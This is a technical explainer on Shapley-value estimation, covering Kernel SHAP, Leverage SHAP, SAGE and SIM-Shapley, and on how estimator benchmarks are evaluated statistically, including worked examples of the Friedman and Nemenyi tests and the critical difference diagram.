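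Averaging an order with its reverse works in this game for a similar reason. The whole interaction between features 1 and 2 goes to whichever comes second, and reversing the order gives it to the other, so on average they share it equally. This no longer works when three features interact. Suppose all three together add a further 6, making the exact values (9.5, 8, 3.5). The extra 6 goes to the last feature in an order, and to the first when that order is reversed, so the middle feature never gets a share. The orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 now average to (10.5, 6, 4.5), with an MAE of 1.33.

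Fumagalli and colleagues explain pairing for games in general. Any game is the sum of an odd part and an even part,

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(\bar S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(\bar S)}{2},$$

where $\bar S$ is the complement of $S$. A feature's Shapley value gives $v(S)$ and $v(\bar S)$ equal and opposite weights, so the even part cancels out. With an unpaired sample, the even part still distorts the regression. With a paired sample, the regression fits the two parts separately, and the even part no longer affects the estimates.

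A sample of $m$ paired coalitions provides only $m/2$ independent observations. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore note that pairing need not always outperform unpaired sampling, although it consistently did in their comparisons.

### What Leverage SHAP changes

Kernel SHAP's sampling favors very small and very large coalitions. With 101 features, about 19 percent of its draws contain only one feature or all but one. Leverage SHAP gives every coalition size the same total probability, which reduces that share to 2 percent. It can do this by drawing a size at random and then a random coalition of that size.

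Leverage SHAP is named after leverage scores, which measure how much a single data point can influence a regression. Sampling points in proportion to their scores is a standard way to approximate a large regression with a small one, but calculating the scores normally requires going through every point, which here means every coalition. Musco and Witter prove that the score of a coalition of size $s$ is $1/\binom{d}{s}$, so the scores for each size add up to 1.

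Leverage SHAP also has a proven accuracy guarantee. For any fixed probability of success, on the order of $d\log d+d/\epsilon$ evaluations are enough to bring the weighted squared misfit within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of its minimum. The relative squared error of the attributions is then at most $\epsilon\gamma$, where $\gamma$ measures how poorly an additive function fits the game. In the three-feature example, $\gamma$ is 0.69, and its median was between 0.14 and 0.40 on the four smallest datasets in the paper.

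Leverage SHAP also uses pairing and samples without replacement, so it never evaluates the same coalition twice. The version in the main experiments fixes the number of coalitions of each size instead of drawing it at random. The proof does not strictly cover this version, but a version with random counts performed about as well.

### Results on eight datasets

Musco and Witter trained XGBoost models, which add up the outputs of many trees, on eight datasets from the SHAP library and computed the exact values with TreeSHAP. They compared Leverage SHAP with plain Kernel SHAP and with the SHAP library's optimized version. Like Leverage SHAP, the optimized version uses pairing, and it evaluates all coalitions of a given size when the budget allows. They ran each setting 100 times, with budgets from 5 to 160 coalitions per feature.

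The revised version of the paper, whose figures may differ from those of the first, gives these relative squared errors at 10 coalitions per feature:

| Dataset | Features | Kernel SHAP, median | Kernel SHAP, mean | Optimized, median | Optimized, mean | Leverage SHAP, median | Leverage SHAP, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 4 | 0.00026 | 0.0326 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
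| California | 8 | 0.0177 | 0.0300 | 0.00205 | 0.00301 | 0.00012 | 0.00025 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.0237 | 0.0592 | 0.00367 | 0.00791 | 0.00099 | 0.00227 |
| Adult | 12 | 0.0412 | 0.0596 | 0.00491 | 0.0104 | 0.00102 | 0.00416 |
| Correlated | 60 | 0.0405 | 0.0471 | 0.00848 | 0.0117 | 0.00484 | 0.00662 |
| Independent | 60 | 0.0207 | 0.0269 | 0.00459 | 0.00507 | 0.00233 | 0.00257 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0380 | 0.0542 | 0.00408 | 0.00713 | 0.00232 | 0.00505 |
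| Communities | 101 | 0.0876 | 0.118 | 0.0161 | 0.0231 | 0.00916 | 0.0139 |

Leverage SHAP has the lowest error on seven datasets and ties with optimized Kernel SHAP on IRIS. IRIS has four features and therefore only 16 coalitions. The budget is 40, so both methods evaluate every coalition and solve the full regression. The tie is not evidence of how well they sample, and any ranking of the methods has to rank them joint first on IRIS. Plain Kernel SHAP samples with replacement and still has some error after 40 draws.

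The error of about 10⁻¹³ on IRIS also rules out the kind of mismatch between marginal and conditional values described earlier. If TreeSHAP had used a different value function from the estimators, a gap would have remained even with every coalition evaluated.

Averaged over all datasets and budgets without a tie, Leverage SHAP has half the squared error of the optimized version. The error ratios in the paper's appendix average 0.25 for three datasets with few features (California, Diabetes and Adult) but 0.65 for the four with 60 or more. Because the errors are squared, a ratio of 0.65 means that a typical error in an attribution is only about 20 percent smaller.

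The appendix also tests versions of the estimators with some of the changes left out. From its mean errors at 10 coalitions per feature, one can calculate how much each change helps. The table shows the factor by which each one divides the error:

| Dataset | Equal weight per size | Pairing | No replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1.1 | 50 | 2.4 |
| Diabetes | 1.0 | 14 | 1.6 |
| Adult | 1.3 | 10 | 1.1 |
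| Correlated | 1.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 1.6 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| NHANES | 1.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Communities | 1.9 | 4.8 | 1.0 |

Pairing reduces error far more than Leverage SHAP's new sampling probabilities do. The probabilities help mainly on the larger datasets, where they cut the error by about 40 to 50 percent. Sampling without replacement helps only when the budget covers a sizable share of all coalitions.

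Musco and Witter also added random noise to every coalition's value, to imitate values averaged over a limited background. Leverage SHAP still had the lowest error, or tied for it, with noise of standard deviation up to 0.1. At 0.5 and above, the noise dominated and the optimized version was sometimes slightly ahead. The noise was independent for each coalition, whereas a small fixed background shifts the values of many coalitions together, so the test only roughly imitates background error.

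### Medians, quartiles and relative error

Musco and Witter plot the median error with a band from the first to the third quartile. They explain that the mean minus the standard deviation would be negative for small errors. This happens when most errors are small and a few are large. For example, the errors 0.001, 0.001, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.044 have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.017, so the mean minus the standard deviation is −0.007. Errors cannot be negative, and a logarithmic axis cannot show negative values. The same errors have a median of 0.002 and quartiles of 0.001 and 0.002.

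The median and quartiles do not reflect the 0.044, though, and a user may care most about such failures, so the mean is worth reading alongside them. On Adult, Leverage SHAP's mean error of 0.00416 is above its third quartile of 0.00362, so a minority of bad runs accounts for much of the mean.

The quartiles do not measure stability either, because each run explains a different input. On IRIS, two methods with no sampling error still have errors ranging from 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ at the first quartile to 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the third because the inputs differ. In the other rows, the spread mixes differences between inputs with differences between samples, so it does not show how much an explanation of one prediction would change if someone repeated it.

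Relative squared error has no units, which matters for these datasets. In Fumagalli and colleagues' tests, Leverage SHAP's plain mean squared error is about 1,200 times as high on the Communities data (their "Crime" problem) as on NHANES. In Musco and Witter's tests, its relative error is only 2.7 times as high. The two studies use different models and budgets, but most of the 1,200-fold gap probably comes from the units.

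Relative squared error can be very large when attributions are small, which can happen when a prediction is close to the average. Suppose an estimator is off by 0.1 on one feature and −0.1 on another. If the exact values are (7.5, 6, 1.5), the relative squared error is 0.0002. If they are (0.3, −0.2, −0.1), it is 0.14, almost 700 times as high. A few predictions like the second can dominate a mean over many inputs, which is another reason to look at medians.

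No estimator can avoid this problem entirely. Musco and Witter consider a game that is zero for every coalition and another that is zero for all but one unknown coalition. To guarantee every attribution to within a constant factor, an estimator would have to distinguish the two games, which can take $2^d$ evaluations. Relative squared error is slightly less affected because it divides by the sum of all features' squared attributions, so one tiny attribution doesn't inflate the error if the others are large.

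### How later studies obtain their reference values

Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP builds on the odd part of the game. It fits a tree model to the sampled coalitions, uses it to find the most important odd interactions, and adds these to the Leverage SHAP regression. With 10,000 coalitions and about 1,000 regression terms, OddSHAP's squared error was at most a sixth of Leverage SHAP's on every problem, and 1/62 of it on Cancer. The evaluation covers 30 predictions per problem. The reference values come from enumeration for a language model with 14 players and an image model with 16, and from TreeSHAP for six XGBoost models. The TreeSHAP values use the marginal value function with 50 background rows, which matches the game that the estimators sample.

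Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduce EASE in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*. EASE uses 20 percent of its budget on a pilot sample. It fits a simple function to the pilot values, finds the coalition sizes where that function is least accurate, and concentrates the remaining samples there. The final estimate combines the exact Shapley values of a fitted function with a correction for that function's errors.

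Their tests get reference values from formulas for synthetic games with up to 160 players, enumeration for images with 16 patches, and a tree algorithm for random forests with 30 to 101 features. None of these works for their data-valuation problem, where the players are the 50 US states. Each state contributes 500 training examples to a model that predicts whether residents of Pennsylvania earn more than $50,000, and evaluating a coalition means training a new model.

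For this problem, Liu and colleagues use a separate run of the OFA estimator as the reference, with 4,000 evaluations per player, or 200,000 in total. The estimators being compared get at most 200 per player. A reference with 20 times the largest budget should be accurate enough to show large differences between estimators, although its own sampling error affects every measured error. The separate run matters because OFA is also one of the estimators being compared, and its error would look smaller if it shared samples with the reference.

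When a tree model is too large for an outside reference, Mohammadi and colleagues check whether the attributions add up to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$, as exact Shapley values must, and report the largest violation. This check needs only two values of the game, so it takes little compute at any size, and it can reveal rounding errors or a leaf that the program missed.

However, a correct total does not guarantee correct attributions. The estimate (6, 9, 0) adds up to 15 but has an MAE of 2, and swapping any two features' attributions leaves the total unchanged. For many sampling estimators, the check cannot reveal errors in the attributions because the total is always right. Any random order gives the right total, and Leverage SHAP and OddSHAP impose it as a constraint at any budget. The check is informative for QuadraSHAP because its calculation does not force the total to be right.

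### Do tree models favor some estimators?

Testing on Musco and Witter's trees clearly favors estimators that assume simple interactions. A leaf's game involves only the features on its path, and these trees have at most four features per path, so unlike neural networks, they cannot produce interactions among more than four features. Fumagalli and colleagues write a game as a sum of odd- and even-order terms and show that pairing removes the even ones. For these trees, that leaves third-order terms as the only source of error in a paired regression.

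The clearest evidence comes from FFD-RD, which evaluates a predetermined set of coalitions and assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. In Fumagalli and colleagues' tests, its mean squared error was about 1/2,900 of permutation sampling's on the Estate trees and 1/170 on the Cancer trees. Its error was 2.6 times as high as permutation sampling's on the language model and 4.4 times as high on the image model. It ranked first of ten estimators on Cancer but tenth of eleven on the image model. Fumagalli and colleagues estimated that interactions among more than five features were negligible in the tree models but substantial in the neural networks.

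Tests on tree models can also understate an estimator's advantage. EASE had the lowest error for most budgets on all six of Liu and colleagues' real-data problems, but its lead was smaller on the three random forests than on the image and data-valuation problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that a simple additive function already describes the forests well, which leaves little for EASE's targeted sampling to correct. In their synthetic games, EASE's lead over a similar estimator also shrank as single-feature and pairwise effects became more dominant.

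Fumagalli and colleagues' results do not show that tree problems generally favor estimators that fit a tree model to the sampled coalitions. Their tree-fitting estimator, without any correction, had a higher error than Leverage SHAP on five of the six tree problems. Even when a game comes from trees, it is apparently not always easy to learn from a limited sample of coalitions.

The main results for Leverage SHAP do not seem to depend on tree models. It also outperformed permutation sampling on the language and image models, and pairing helped there too. The size of the improvement may not carry over, especially the fiftyfold gain from pairing on California.

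Models other than trees could provide a useful contrast at large sizes. QuadraSHAP computes exact values for models that multiply one factor per feature, such as the Cox models used in survival analysis. On one with 396,065 features, the full calculation took 311 seconds per explanation. A shorter version took 0.36 seconds and differed by at most 1.75 × 10⁻⁷ for any feature. If feature $j$ contributes a factor of $u_j$ when present and 1 when absent, the Möbius interaction of a feature set $T$ is $\prod_{j\in T}(u_j-1)$, so interactions of every order can occur. Testing sampling estimators on such models would show how much their accuracy depends on trees having short paths.

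## SAGE: checking estimates of global importance

The SAGE algorithm of Covert and colleagues samples labelled rows, background rows and feature orders. On small problems where the exact values are known, one can work out how much error each kind of sampling causes.

### The sampling algorithm

The algorithm starts by computing the model's mean prediction over the dataset. It then runs $n$ iterations of these steps:

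1. Draw a labelled example $(x, y)$ at random and compute the loss of the mean prediction on it.
2. Draw a random order of the features.
3. Add the next feature in the order to the coalition. Fill in the absent features from $m$ background rows, average the $m$ predictions, and compute the loss of that average.
4. Credit the new feature with the fall in loss, and repeat step 3 until every feature is present.

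A feature's estimate is its average credit over the $n$ iterations. Each iteration uses only one ordering of the features and one example, whereas computing SAGE values through SHAP would require explaining every example separately.

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) uses a linear model that makes a convenient test. The model returns $2x_1+x_2+x_3$ from five independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome to predict is the model's own output and the loss is squared error, so the exact SAGE values are the squared coefficients, (4, 1, 1, 0, 0).

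Suppose the algorithm draws the example (1, 2, −1, 0.5, 0), whose outcome is 3, and the feature order 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. The mean prediction is 0, with a loss of 9. With a very large background, adding feature 2 moves the prediction to 2 and the loss to 1, so feature 2 gets a credit of 8. Adding feature 1 moves the prediction to 4 but leaves the loss at 1, so feature 1 gets 0. Adding feature 3 moves the prediction to 3 and the loss to 0, so feature 3 gets 1. The credits (0, 8, 1, 0, 0) are far from the exact values, and averaging out the difference takes many examples and orders.

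### What the convergence theorem requires

Covert and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct SAGE values under four conditions. The number of iterations $n$ and the number of background draws $m$ must both grow without limit, the dataset must be arbitrarily large, and the fill-in values must come from the correct conditional distribution. No practical run meets all four. For Gnasso's linear models, one can calculate what each shortfall costs:

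| Departure from the theorem | Resulting error | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ iterations | Random, differs between runs | Standard error of 6.9/√$n$ for feature 1 |
| $m$ background draws | Bias | MAE of 1.12/$m$ |
| $N$ labelled rows | Random, but fixed once the dataset is chosen | Standard error of 6.3/√$N$ for feature 1 |
| Marginal instead of conditional sampling | Bias | MAE of 0.51 when two features have a correlation of 0.8 |

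The first row reflects a second theorem in the paper, that the variance of the estimates falls in proportion to $1/n$. This holds for any $m$ and any way of filling in absent features, so the variance can fall at this rate even when the estimates are converging to the wrong values.

The bias in the second row comes from squaring a noisy average. Gnasso explains that the expected squared loss is too high by the variance of the predictions being averaged, divided by the number of draws, $m$. In the five-feature model with $m=10$, the estimates converge to (4.28, 0.98, 0.98, −0.12, −0.12). The two irrelevant features get negative values because, when one of them comes first in an order, the algorithm replaces the precise mean prediction with a noisy average of ten predictions. The algorithm is unbiased only if the coalition values are free of this noise, though *Efficient SAGE Estimation via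 Causal Structure Learning* (2023) describes it as unbiased.

Gnasso removes this bias by splitting the draws into two independent halves, averaging the predictions in each half, and multiplying the errors of the two averages instead of squaring the error of the combined average. Because the noise in the two halves is independent, it cancels out on average. Covert and colleagues instead rely on a large background, with 512 rows for three of their five datasets. At that size, the bias in the linear example would average about 0.002.

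The number of labelled rows matters much more here. With 500 rows, the standard error for feature 1 is about 0.28, or 7 percent of its exact value, even if the algorithm uses every possible order. More iterations do not reduce this error because they draw from the same 500 rows. The error can be ignored only if the goal is to measure the feature's importance on those rows rather than in the population.

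The last row of the table comes from the model $2x_1+x_3$, in which feature 2 has no effect on the output but has a correlation of 0.8 with feature 1. The exact values are (2.72, 1.28, 1, 0, 0) under the conditional definition and (4, 0, 1, 0, 0) under the marginal one. The algorithm uses marginal sampling, so it would converge to the marginal values.

### Deciding when to stop

The algorithm can estimate each feature's standard error $\sigma_i/\sqrt n$ as it runs. Covert and colleagues treat the estimates as converged when the largest standard error is a small enough fraction $t$ of the range of the estimates:

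$$\max_i\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt n}<t\Bigl(\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i\Bigr),$$

with $t=0.01$ as their example. In the five-feature model the range is 4, so the largest standard error has to fall below 0.04, which takes about 30,000 iterations. If the dataset has only 500 rows, the error from the choice of rows is then still about seven times as large as the error that the rule measures.

Dividing by the range makes the rule independent of the units of the loss. But when all features are about equally important, the range of the estimates is mostly noise and shrinks as fast as the standard errors, so the run may never stop.

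Covert and colleagues also used this rule to obtain reference values. To compare their algorithm with the slower route through SHAP, they ran the algorithm until it converged at $t=0.01$ and treated the result as correct. They then scored shorter runs of both methods against it by mean squared error and correlation. SHAP needed 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations. The reference is good enough to establish a gap of that size, but comparing against it cannot reveal a bias that it shares with the shorter SAGE runs. The reference also has sampling error, so an independent run of the same length would differ from it by about 1.4 times the standard error of a single run.

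The same standard errors give confidence intervals. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) decided not to offer these intervals for statistical inference in *xplainfi*, a software package for feature importance, because nobody had established how often the intervals contain the true value. Gnasso measured this for a related conditional estimator. Over 100 simulated datasets of 500 rows, its 95 percent intervals for the five independent features contained the exact value 91 to 96 percent of the time.

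The intervals failed when two features had a correlation of 0.9. For one of these features, coverage was 76 percent with 500 rows and only 46 percent with 2,000. The estimated standard error fell from 0.29 to 0.15, but the standard deviation between repeats fell only from 0.51 to 0.46. The estimator learns the relationship between the features from the data, and its standard error leaves out the error in that learned relationship. A stopping rule based on such a standard error would stop too early.

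### Exact values on a small problem

An exact SAGE calculation evaluates every coalition on every labelled row, using every background row. For example, 10 features give 1,024 coalitions. If the same 1,000 rows serve as both labelled and background data, the empty and full coalitions together need only the model's 1,000 ordinary predictions. Each of the other 1,022 coalitions needs 1,000 × 1,000 predictions, which makes about 1.02 billion in total. At a million predictions per second, the calculation would take 17 minutes. With 20 features, it would take 12 days.

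The result is exact for the marginal game defined by those 1,000 rows. Computing exact conditional values would also require the true conditional distributions, which are usually known only for simulated data such as Gnasso's.

With few features, the exact calculation can take fewer predictions than sampling. For the five-feature model with 1,000 rows, it takes about 30 million predictions, while the 30,000 iterations that the stopping rule requires would take 120 million with the same background. For 10 features, the exact calculation takes as many predictions as about 114,000 iterations of sampling. Stored games, such as the global-explanation games in shapiq, avoid the need to repeat the calculation.

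Burk and colleagues compared the marginal SAGE scores of three packages on the bike-sharing data, which have 12 features. Their own package and fippy largely agreed, but the original SAGE software, run with a regression-based estimator, gave a different pattern. Agreement between two packages suggests that the third is wrong but does not prove it. Exact values could have settled the disagreement. Burk and colleagues also rescaled each package's scores to a common range before comparing them, so a package whose scores were all double the exact values would have looked correct.

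For 100 feature orders, their package evaluates up to 1 + 12 × 100 = 1,201 coalitions. Evaluating all 4,096 would have taken only about 3.4 times as much computation and would have shown which scores were right for a given model and background.

### Correlation as a substitute for error

SIM-Shapley was introduced in 2025 to compute SAGE and SHAP values faster. At each iteration, it samples ten new coalitions per feature and solves a regression like Kernel SHAP's, with an added penalty on large attributions. It then averages the solution with its running estimate. A variant called Stable-SIM-Shapley also corrects for starting the running estimate at zero.

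Its developers evaluated both versions on four datasets by running time and by Pearson correlation with an existing estimator. That estimator is SAGE for global importance and Kernel SHAP for single predictions. The comparison with Kernel SHAP gave these averages:

| Dataset | Features | SIM-Shapley, seconds | Stable version, seconds | Kernel SHAP, seconds | SIM-Shapley, correlation | Stable version, correlation |
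|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike | 12 | 8.48 | 8.59 | 12.62 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Credit | 20 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 3.11 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Bank | 16 | 1.73 | 2.30 | 7.49 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Airbnb | 15 | 1.76 | 1.62 | 3.20 | 0.911 | 0.912 |

The time savings range from about a third on Bike to about 85 percent on Credit. The correlations are harder to interpret. The developers use them because estimates of the same game should agree apart from sampling noise, and because plots of one method's estimates against another's fall close to a straight line. A correlation near 1 means that the points lie near a line, but the estimates are equal only if that line has slope 1 and passes through the origin.

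In the five-feature model, doubling every exact value gives (8, 2, 2, 0, 0). The correlation with the exact values is 1, but the MAE is 1.2, the same as the mean absolute importance.

SIM-Shapley forces its estimates to add up to the correct total, and its paper argues that this keeps any bias bounded. The constraint rules out exact doubling, since the doubled values add up to 12 instead of 6, but it still allows the estimate (6.8, 0.8, 0.8, −1.2, −1.2), which adds up to 6 and has a correlation of 1 with the exact values. The MAE of this estimate is 1.12, almost as high as that of the doubled values.

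Such errors can arise in practice, because the SAGE algorithm converges to those values in this example if it uses a single background draw per step. With $m$ draws, each value's distance from the average is too large by a factor of $1+1/m$, so the long-run estimates have a correlation of 1 with the exact values for any $m$. SIM-Shapley's penalty may cause the opposite error by pulling the estimates toward their average. The penalty is small, and the developers report that the method's bias is negligible, but a high correlation is not evidence that it is.

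Agreement with SAGE is also a weaker test than agreement with exact values because the two methods can share an error. If both use the same unrepresentative background rows, both will be wrong in the same direction and their correlation will remain high. Noise in the SAGE estimates can also lower the correlation even if SIM-Shapley is accurate. We therefore cannot calculate SIM-Shapley's error from its correlation with SAGE, whether that correlation is 0.98 or 0.91.

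The correlation can also be about 0.9 when the value for one feature is badly wrong. In the earlier example, the conditional values (2.72, 1.28, 1, 0, 0) and the marginal values (4, 0, 1, 0, 0) have a correlation of 0.88, although feature 2 ranks second in the conditional values and has no importance in the marginal ones.

In the developers' test on emergency-department records with 56 features, the methods chose very different top features for predicting deaths in hospital. SIM-Shapley's top ten include only three of SAGE's, and the stable version's include four. The two SIM-Shapley lists share only two features, while two random lists of ten would share 1.8 on average. The differences in value may be small if many features have nearly equal importance, but each method would still give a reader a different shortlist. An emergency physician judged SIM-Shapley's top-ranked features plausible,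 which is some reassurance about the model but cannot show which list is closest to the exact one.

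## Demšar's critical difference diagram, worked on estimator errors

A benchmark of estimators usually produces a table of errors, with a row for each dataset and a column for each estimator. Readers want to know which estimator is best overall and whether its lead could be due to chance. For the same problem with classifiers, Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended ranking the methods on each dataset, averaging the ranks, and testing whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. The paper also introduced the critical difference diagram, which shows the average ranks and the test results on a single line.

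### Why rank the errors instead of averaging them

Demšar gives two reasons not to average scores over datasets. Scores from different datasets may not be comparable, in which case their average is meaningless. An average is also sensitive to outliers, so one very good or very bad result can outweigh all the others.

Both problems are worse for attribution errors than for classification accuracy, because accuracy always lies between 0 and 1, while an attribution error has the units of the model's output. Suppose estimator A has an MAE of $500 on a model of house prices and 0.02 on a model that predicts a probability, while estimator B has $400 and 0.04. B has the lower average, 200.02 against 250.01. If the first model gives prices in millions of dollars instead, A has the lower average, 0.010 against 0.020. Each estimator has the lower error on one dataset, so their average ranks are both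 1.5 whatever the units.

Comparing Kernel SHAP, its optimized version and Leverage SHAP on tree models shows the effect on real results. In one version of their paper, Musco and Witter report the mean errors without dividing by the size of the attributions, so each row below has its own scale. Ranks are in parentheses.

| Dataset | Kernel SHAP | Optimized Kernel SHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
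| IRIS | 0.00261 (3) | 3.28 × 10⁻¹⁴ (1.5) | 3.28 × 10⁻¹⁴ (1.5) |
| California | 0.0208 (3) | 0.00248 (2) | 0.000186 (1) |
| Diabetes | 15.4 (3) | 2.33 (2) | 0.63 (1) |
| Adult | 0.000139 (3) | 0.0000181 (2) | 0.00000521 (1) |
| Correlated | 0.00298 (3) | 0.000739 (2) | 0.000458 (1) |
| Independent | 0.00324 (3) | 0.000649 (2) | 0.000359 (1) |
| NHANES | 0.0358 (3) | 0.00551 (2) | 0.00385 (1) |
| Communities | 130 (3) | 21.8 (2) | 14.7 (1) |
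| Average | 18.2 (3.00) | 3.02 (1.94) | 1.92 (1.06) |

The Communities data account for 89 to 96 percent of each average error. If Leverage SHAP's error were 100 times as high on Adult, Correlated, Independent and NHANES, Leverage SHAP would be the worst of the three estimators on all four datasets, but its average error would rise only from 1.92 to 1.97. Its average rank would go from 1.06 to 2.06.

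Relative squared error removes the units and gives the same ranks on all eight datasets. The geometric mean, which Rundel and colleagues report alongside average ranks, also helps with attribution errors, because a change of units multiplies every estimator's error on a dataset by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged. Demšar doubts that it helps much with classifiers, since it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the scores. Outliers can still dominate the geometric mean. On IRIS, where the optimized version has only rounding error, plain Kernel SHAP's error is about 80 billion times as high. That one ratio multiplies the geometric mean over the eight datasets by 23, while in the ranking it counts for 1.5 places.

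Ranking discards the size of every difference. The optimized version's error is 13 times Leverage SHAP's on California and 1.4 times on NHANES, but each gap counts as one rank. Demšar accepts averaging across datasets when they are closely related, such as medical records of one disease from several hospitals. A benchmark that explains one kind of model with one kind of output could reasonably average its errors too.

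### The Friedman test

The lowest error on a dataset gets rank 1, and tied methods share the average of the places they occupy. On IRIS, the optimized version and Leverage SHAP occupy places 1 and 2, so both get 1.5. With $k$ methods and $N$ datasets, the average rank of method $j$ is

$$R_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^j,$$

where $r_i^j$ is its rank on dataset $i$. The three rank totals are 24, 15.5 and 8.5, which gives average ranks of 3, 1.94 and 1.06.

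The Friedman test asks whether average ranks this far apart would be surprising if all the methods were equivalent. Every average rank would then be close to $(k+1)/2$, which is 2 for three methods. The test statistic measures how far they are from that value:

$$\chi_F^2=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Bigl(R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\Bigr)^2.$$

Here $k=3$ and $N=8$, so the factor in front is 8. The squared distances from 2 are 1, 0.004 and 0.879, which add up to 1.883, so the statistic is 8 × 1.883 = 15.06. Its maximum is $N(k-1)=16$, which would require the same order on every dataset without ties. (Some software corrects for ties and would report 15.55.)

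For large samples, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. The 5 percent threshold for two degrees of freedom is 5.99, so 15.06 is clearly significant, with a p-value of about 0.0005. Demšar also recommends a less conservative version by Iman and Davenport,

$$F_F=\frac{(N-1)\,\chi_F^2}{N(k-1)-\chi_F^2},$$

which is 112 here, against a threshold of 3.74.

Demšar's rule of thumb for these approximations is more than ten datasets and more than five methods. This example has only eight datasets and three methods, but it is small enough to calculate the probability directly. If the order on each dataset were random, seven datasets would all agree once in 46,656 times, and IRIS would then rank the same method last one time in three. The exact p-value is therefore about 1 in 140,000, so eight datasets are enough to show that the three estimators are not all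 equivalent.

### The Nemenyi test and the diagram

The Friedman test does not identify which methods differ. Demšar uses the Nemenyi test to compare all pairs. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

$$\mathrm{CD}=q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference between two methods' average ranks when the order on every dataset is random. With three methods, two random ranks differ by 1 in two-thirds of cases and by 2 in the rest. Each method is equally likely to be ahead, so the mean difference is zero and the variance is $\frac{2}{3}\cdot 1^2 + \frac{1}{3}\cdot 2^2 = 2$. Averaging over eight datasets gives a standard error of $\sqrt{2/8}=0.5$.

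The multiplier $q_\alpha$ adjusts for the number of pairs compared. At the 5 percent level, it is 1.96 for two methods. With more methods, the largest gap is more likely to be big by chance, so $q_{0.05}$ rises to 2.343 for three methods and 3.164 for ten. In the example, CD = 2.343 × 0.5 = 1.17.

To draw the diagram, one marks each method's average rank on a line and adds a bar under every group of methods whose ranks all lie within one critical difference of each other. Demšar puts the best ranks on the right:

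```
|----------------------|  CD = 1.17

3                   2                   1
|---------|---------|---------|---------|
|                    |                 |
|====================|                 |
                     |=================|
Kernel SHAP (3.00)   Optimized (1.94)  Leverage SHAP (1.06)
```

Plain Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP are 1.94 ranks apart, more than the critical difference of 1.17, so no bar joins them. Optimized Kernel SHAP is 1.06 ranks from plain Kernel SHAP and 0.88 from Leverage SHAP. Both gaps are below the critical difference, so a bar joins each of these pairs.

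A bar means that the test has not shown a difference between the methods, not that they are equal. If the optimized version were equal to both of its neighbors, the neighbors would be equal to each other, but the test finds that they differ. Demšar describes a similar case with four versions of a decision-tree algorithm on 14 datasets. At the 10 percent level, one version is within a critical difference of both a better group and a worse one. Demšar calls it "statistical nonsense" to conclude that this version belongs to both groups, and says only that the data are insufficient to place it.

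### Why the test misses a consistent difference

The optimized version has a lower error than plain Kernel SHAP on all eight datasets, and Leverage SHAP has a lower error than the optimized version on seven and ties with it on one. The Nemenyi test detects neither difference because it has low power, meaning it often fails to detect real differences.

The formula for the critical difference contains only $k$, $N$ and $q_\alpha$. Its standard error assumes that the order on each dataset is random, and it does not get smaller when the order is in fact always the same. A method that beats its neighbor on every dataset by one place can never be more than one rank ahead of it. To separate the two, the critical difference has to be at most 1, which requires

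$$N\ge\frac{q_\alpha^2\,k(k+1)}{6}.$$

For three methods, the right-hand side is 10.98. If the methods ranked in the same order on every dataset, bars would still join both neighboring pairs with ten datasets but would disappear with 11. If the optimized version and Leverage SHAP tie on one dataset, as they do on IRIS, separating them takes 13 datasets.

The requirement grows quickly with the number of methods:

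| Methods compared | Datasets needed to separate average ranks one apart |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11 |
| 4 | 22 |
| 5 | 38 |
| 7 | 82 |
| 10 | 184 |

Few studies of explanation methods have that many datasets. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026), for instance, compares seven ways of turning attributions into text on six datasets. The critical difference for a comparison of that size is 3.68 ranks, more than half the distance between first and last place.

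García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, call the Nemenyi test very conservative and note that without many datasets, its users find most differences not significant. *MARS* (2026), a paper on rank statistics, makes the same criticism of its use on few datasets. In Demšar's own example with 14 datasets, the Friedman test finds a difference at the 5 percent level, but the Nemenyi test does not identify any pair that differs significantly.

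The result can also depend on the significance level. At 10 percent, $q$ falls to 2.052 and the critical difference to 1.03. The bar connecting plain and optimized Kernel SHAP then disappears, while the other bar remains.

### N counts datasets, not runs

Musco and Witter ran each estimator 100 times on each of 8 datasets. Demšar stresses that the sample size $N$ is the number of datasets, here 8, and that repeated runs serve only to make each dataset's score reliable. Runs on the same dataset are not independent evidence about how the estimators would perform on a new dataset. Ranking the estimators separately in every run and setting $N=800$ would therefore be a mistake, and would shrink the critical difference from 1.17 to 0.12. Increasing the number of runs per dataset to 1,000 would make the mean errors more precise but leave the critical difference at 1.17.

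Whether $N$ counts runs or games would change the conclusion for the adaptive estimator ShapleyOG. Rundel and colleagues pool ranks over 420 runs, with 30 random seeds for each of 14 games. Depending on the budget, ShapleyOG's average rank is between 1.3 and 1.5, and the runner-up, OddSHAP, averages between 2.0 and 2.6. With seven estimators, the critical difference is 0.44 for $N=420$ but 2.41 for $N=14$. The gap between the two estimators is larger than 0.44 at every budget but always smaller than 2.41, so the test would separate them only with $N=420$. The 420 runs are good evidence that ShapleyOG is more accurate on average over these 14 games, but for a claim about games in general, the relevant $N$ is 14.

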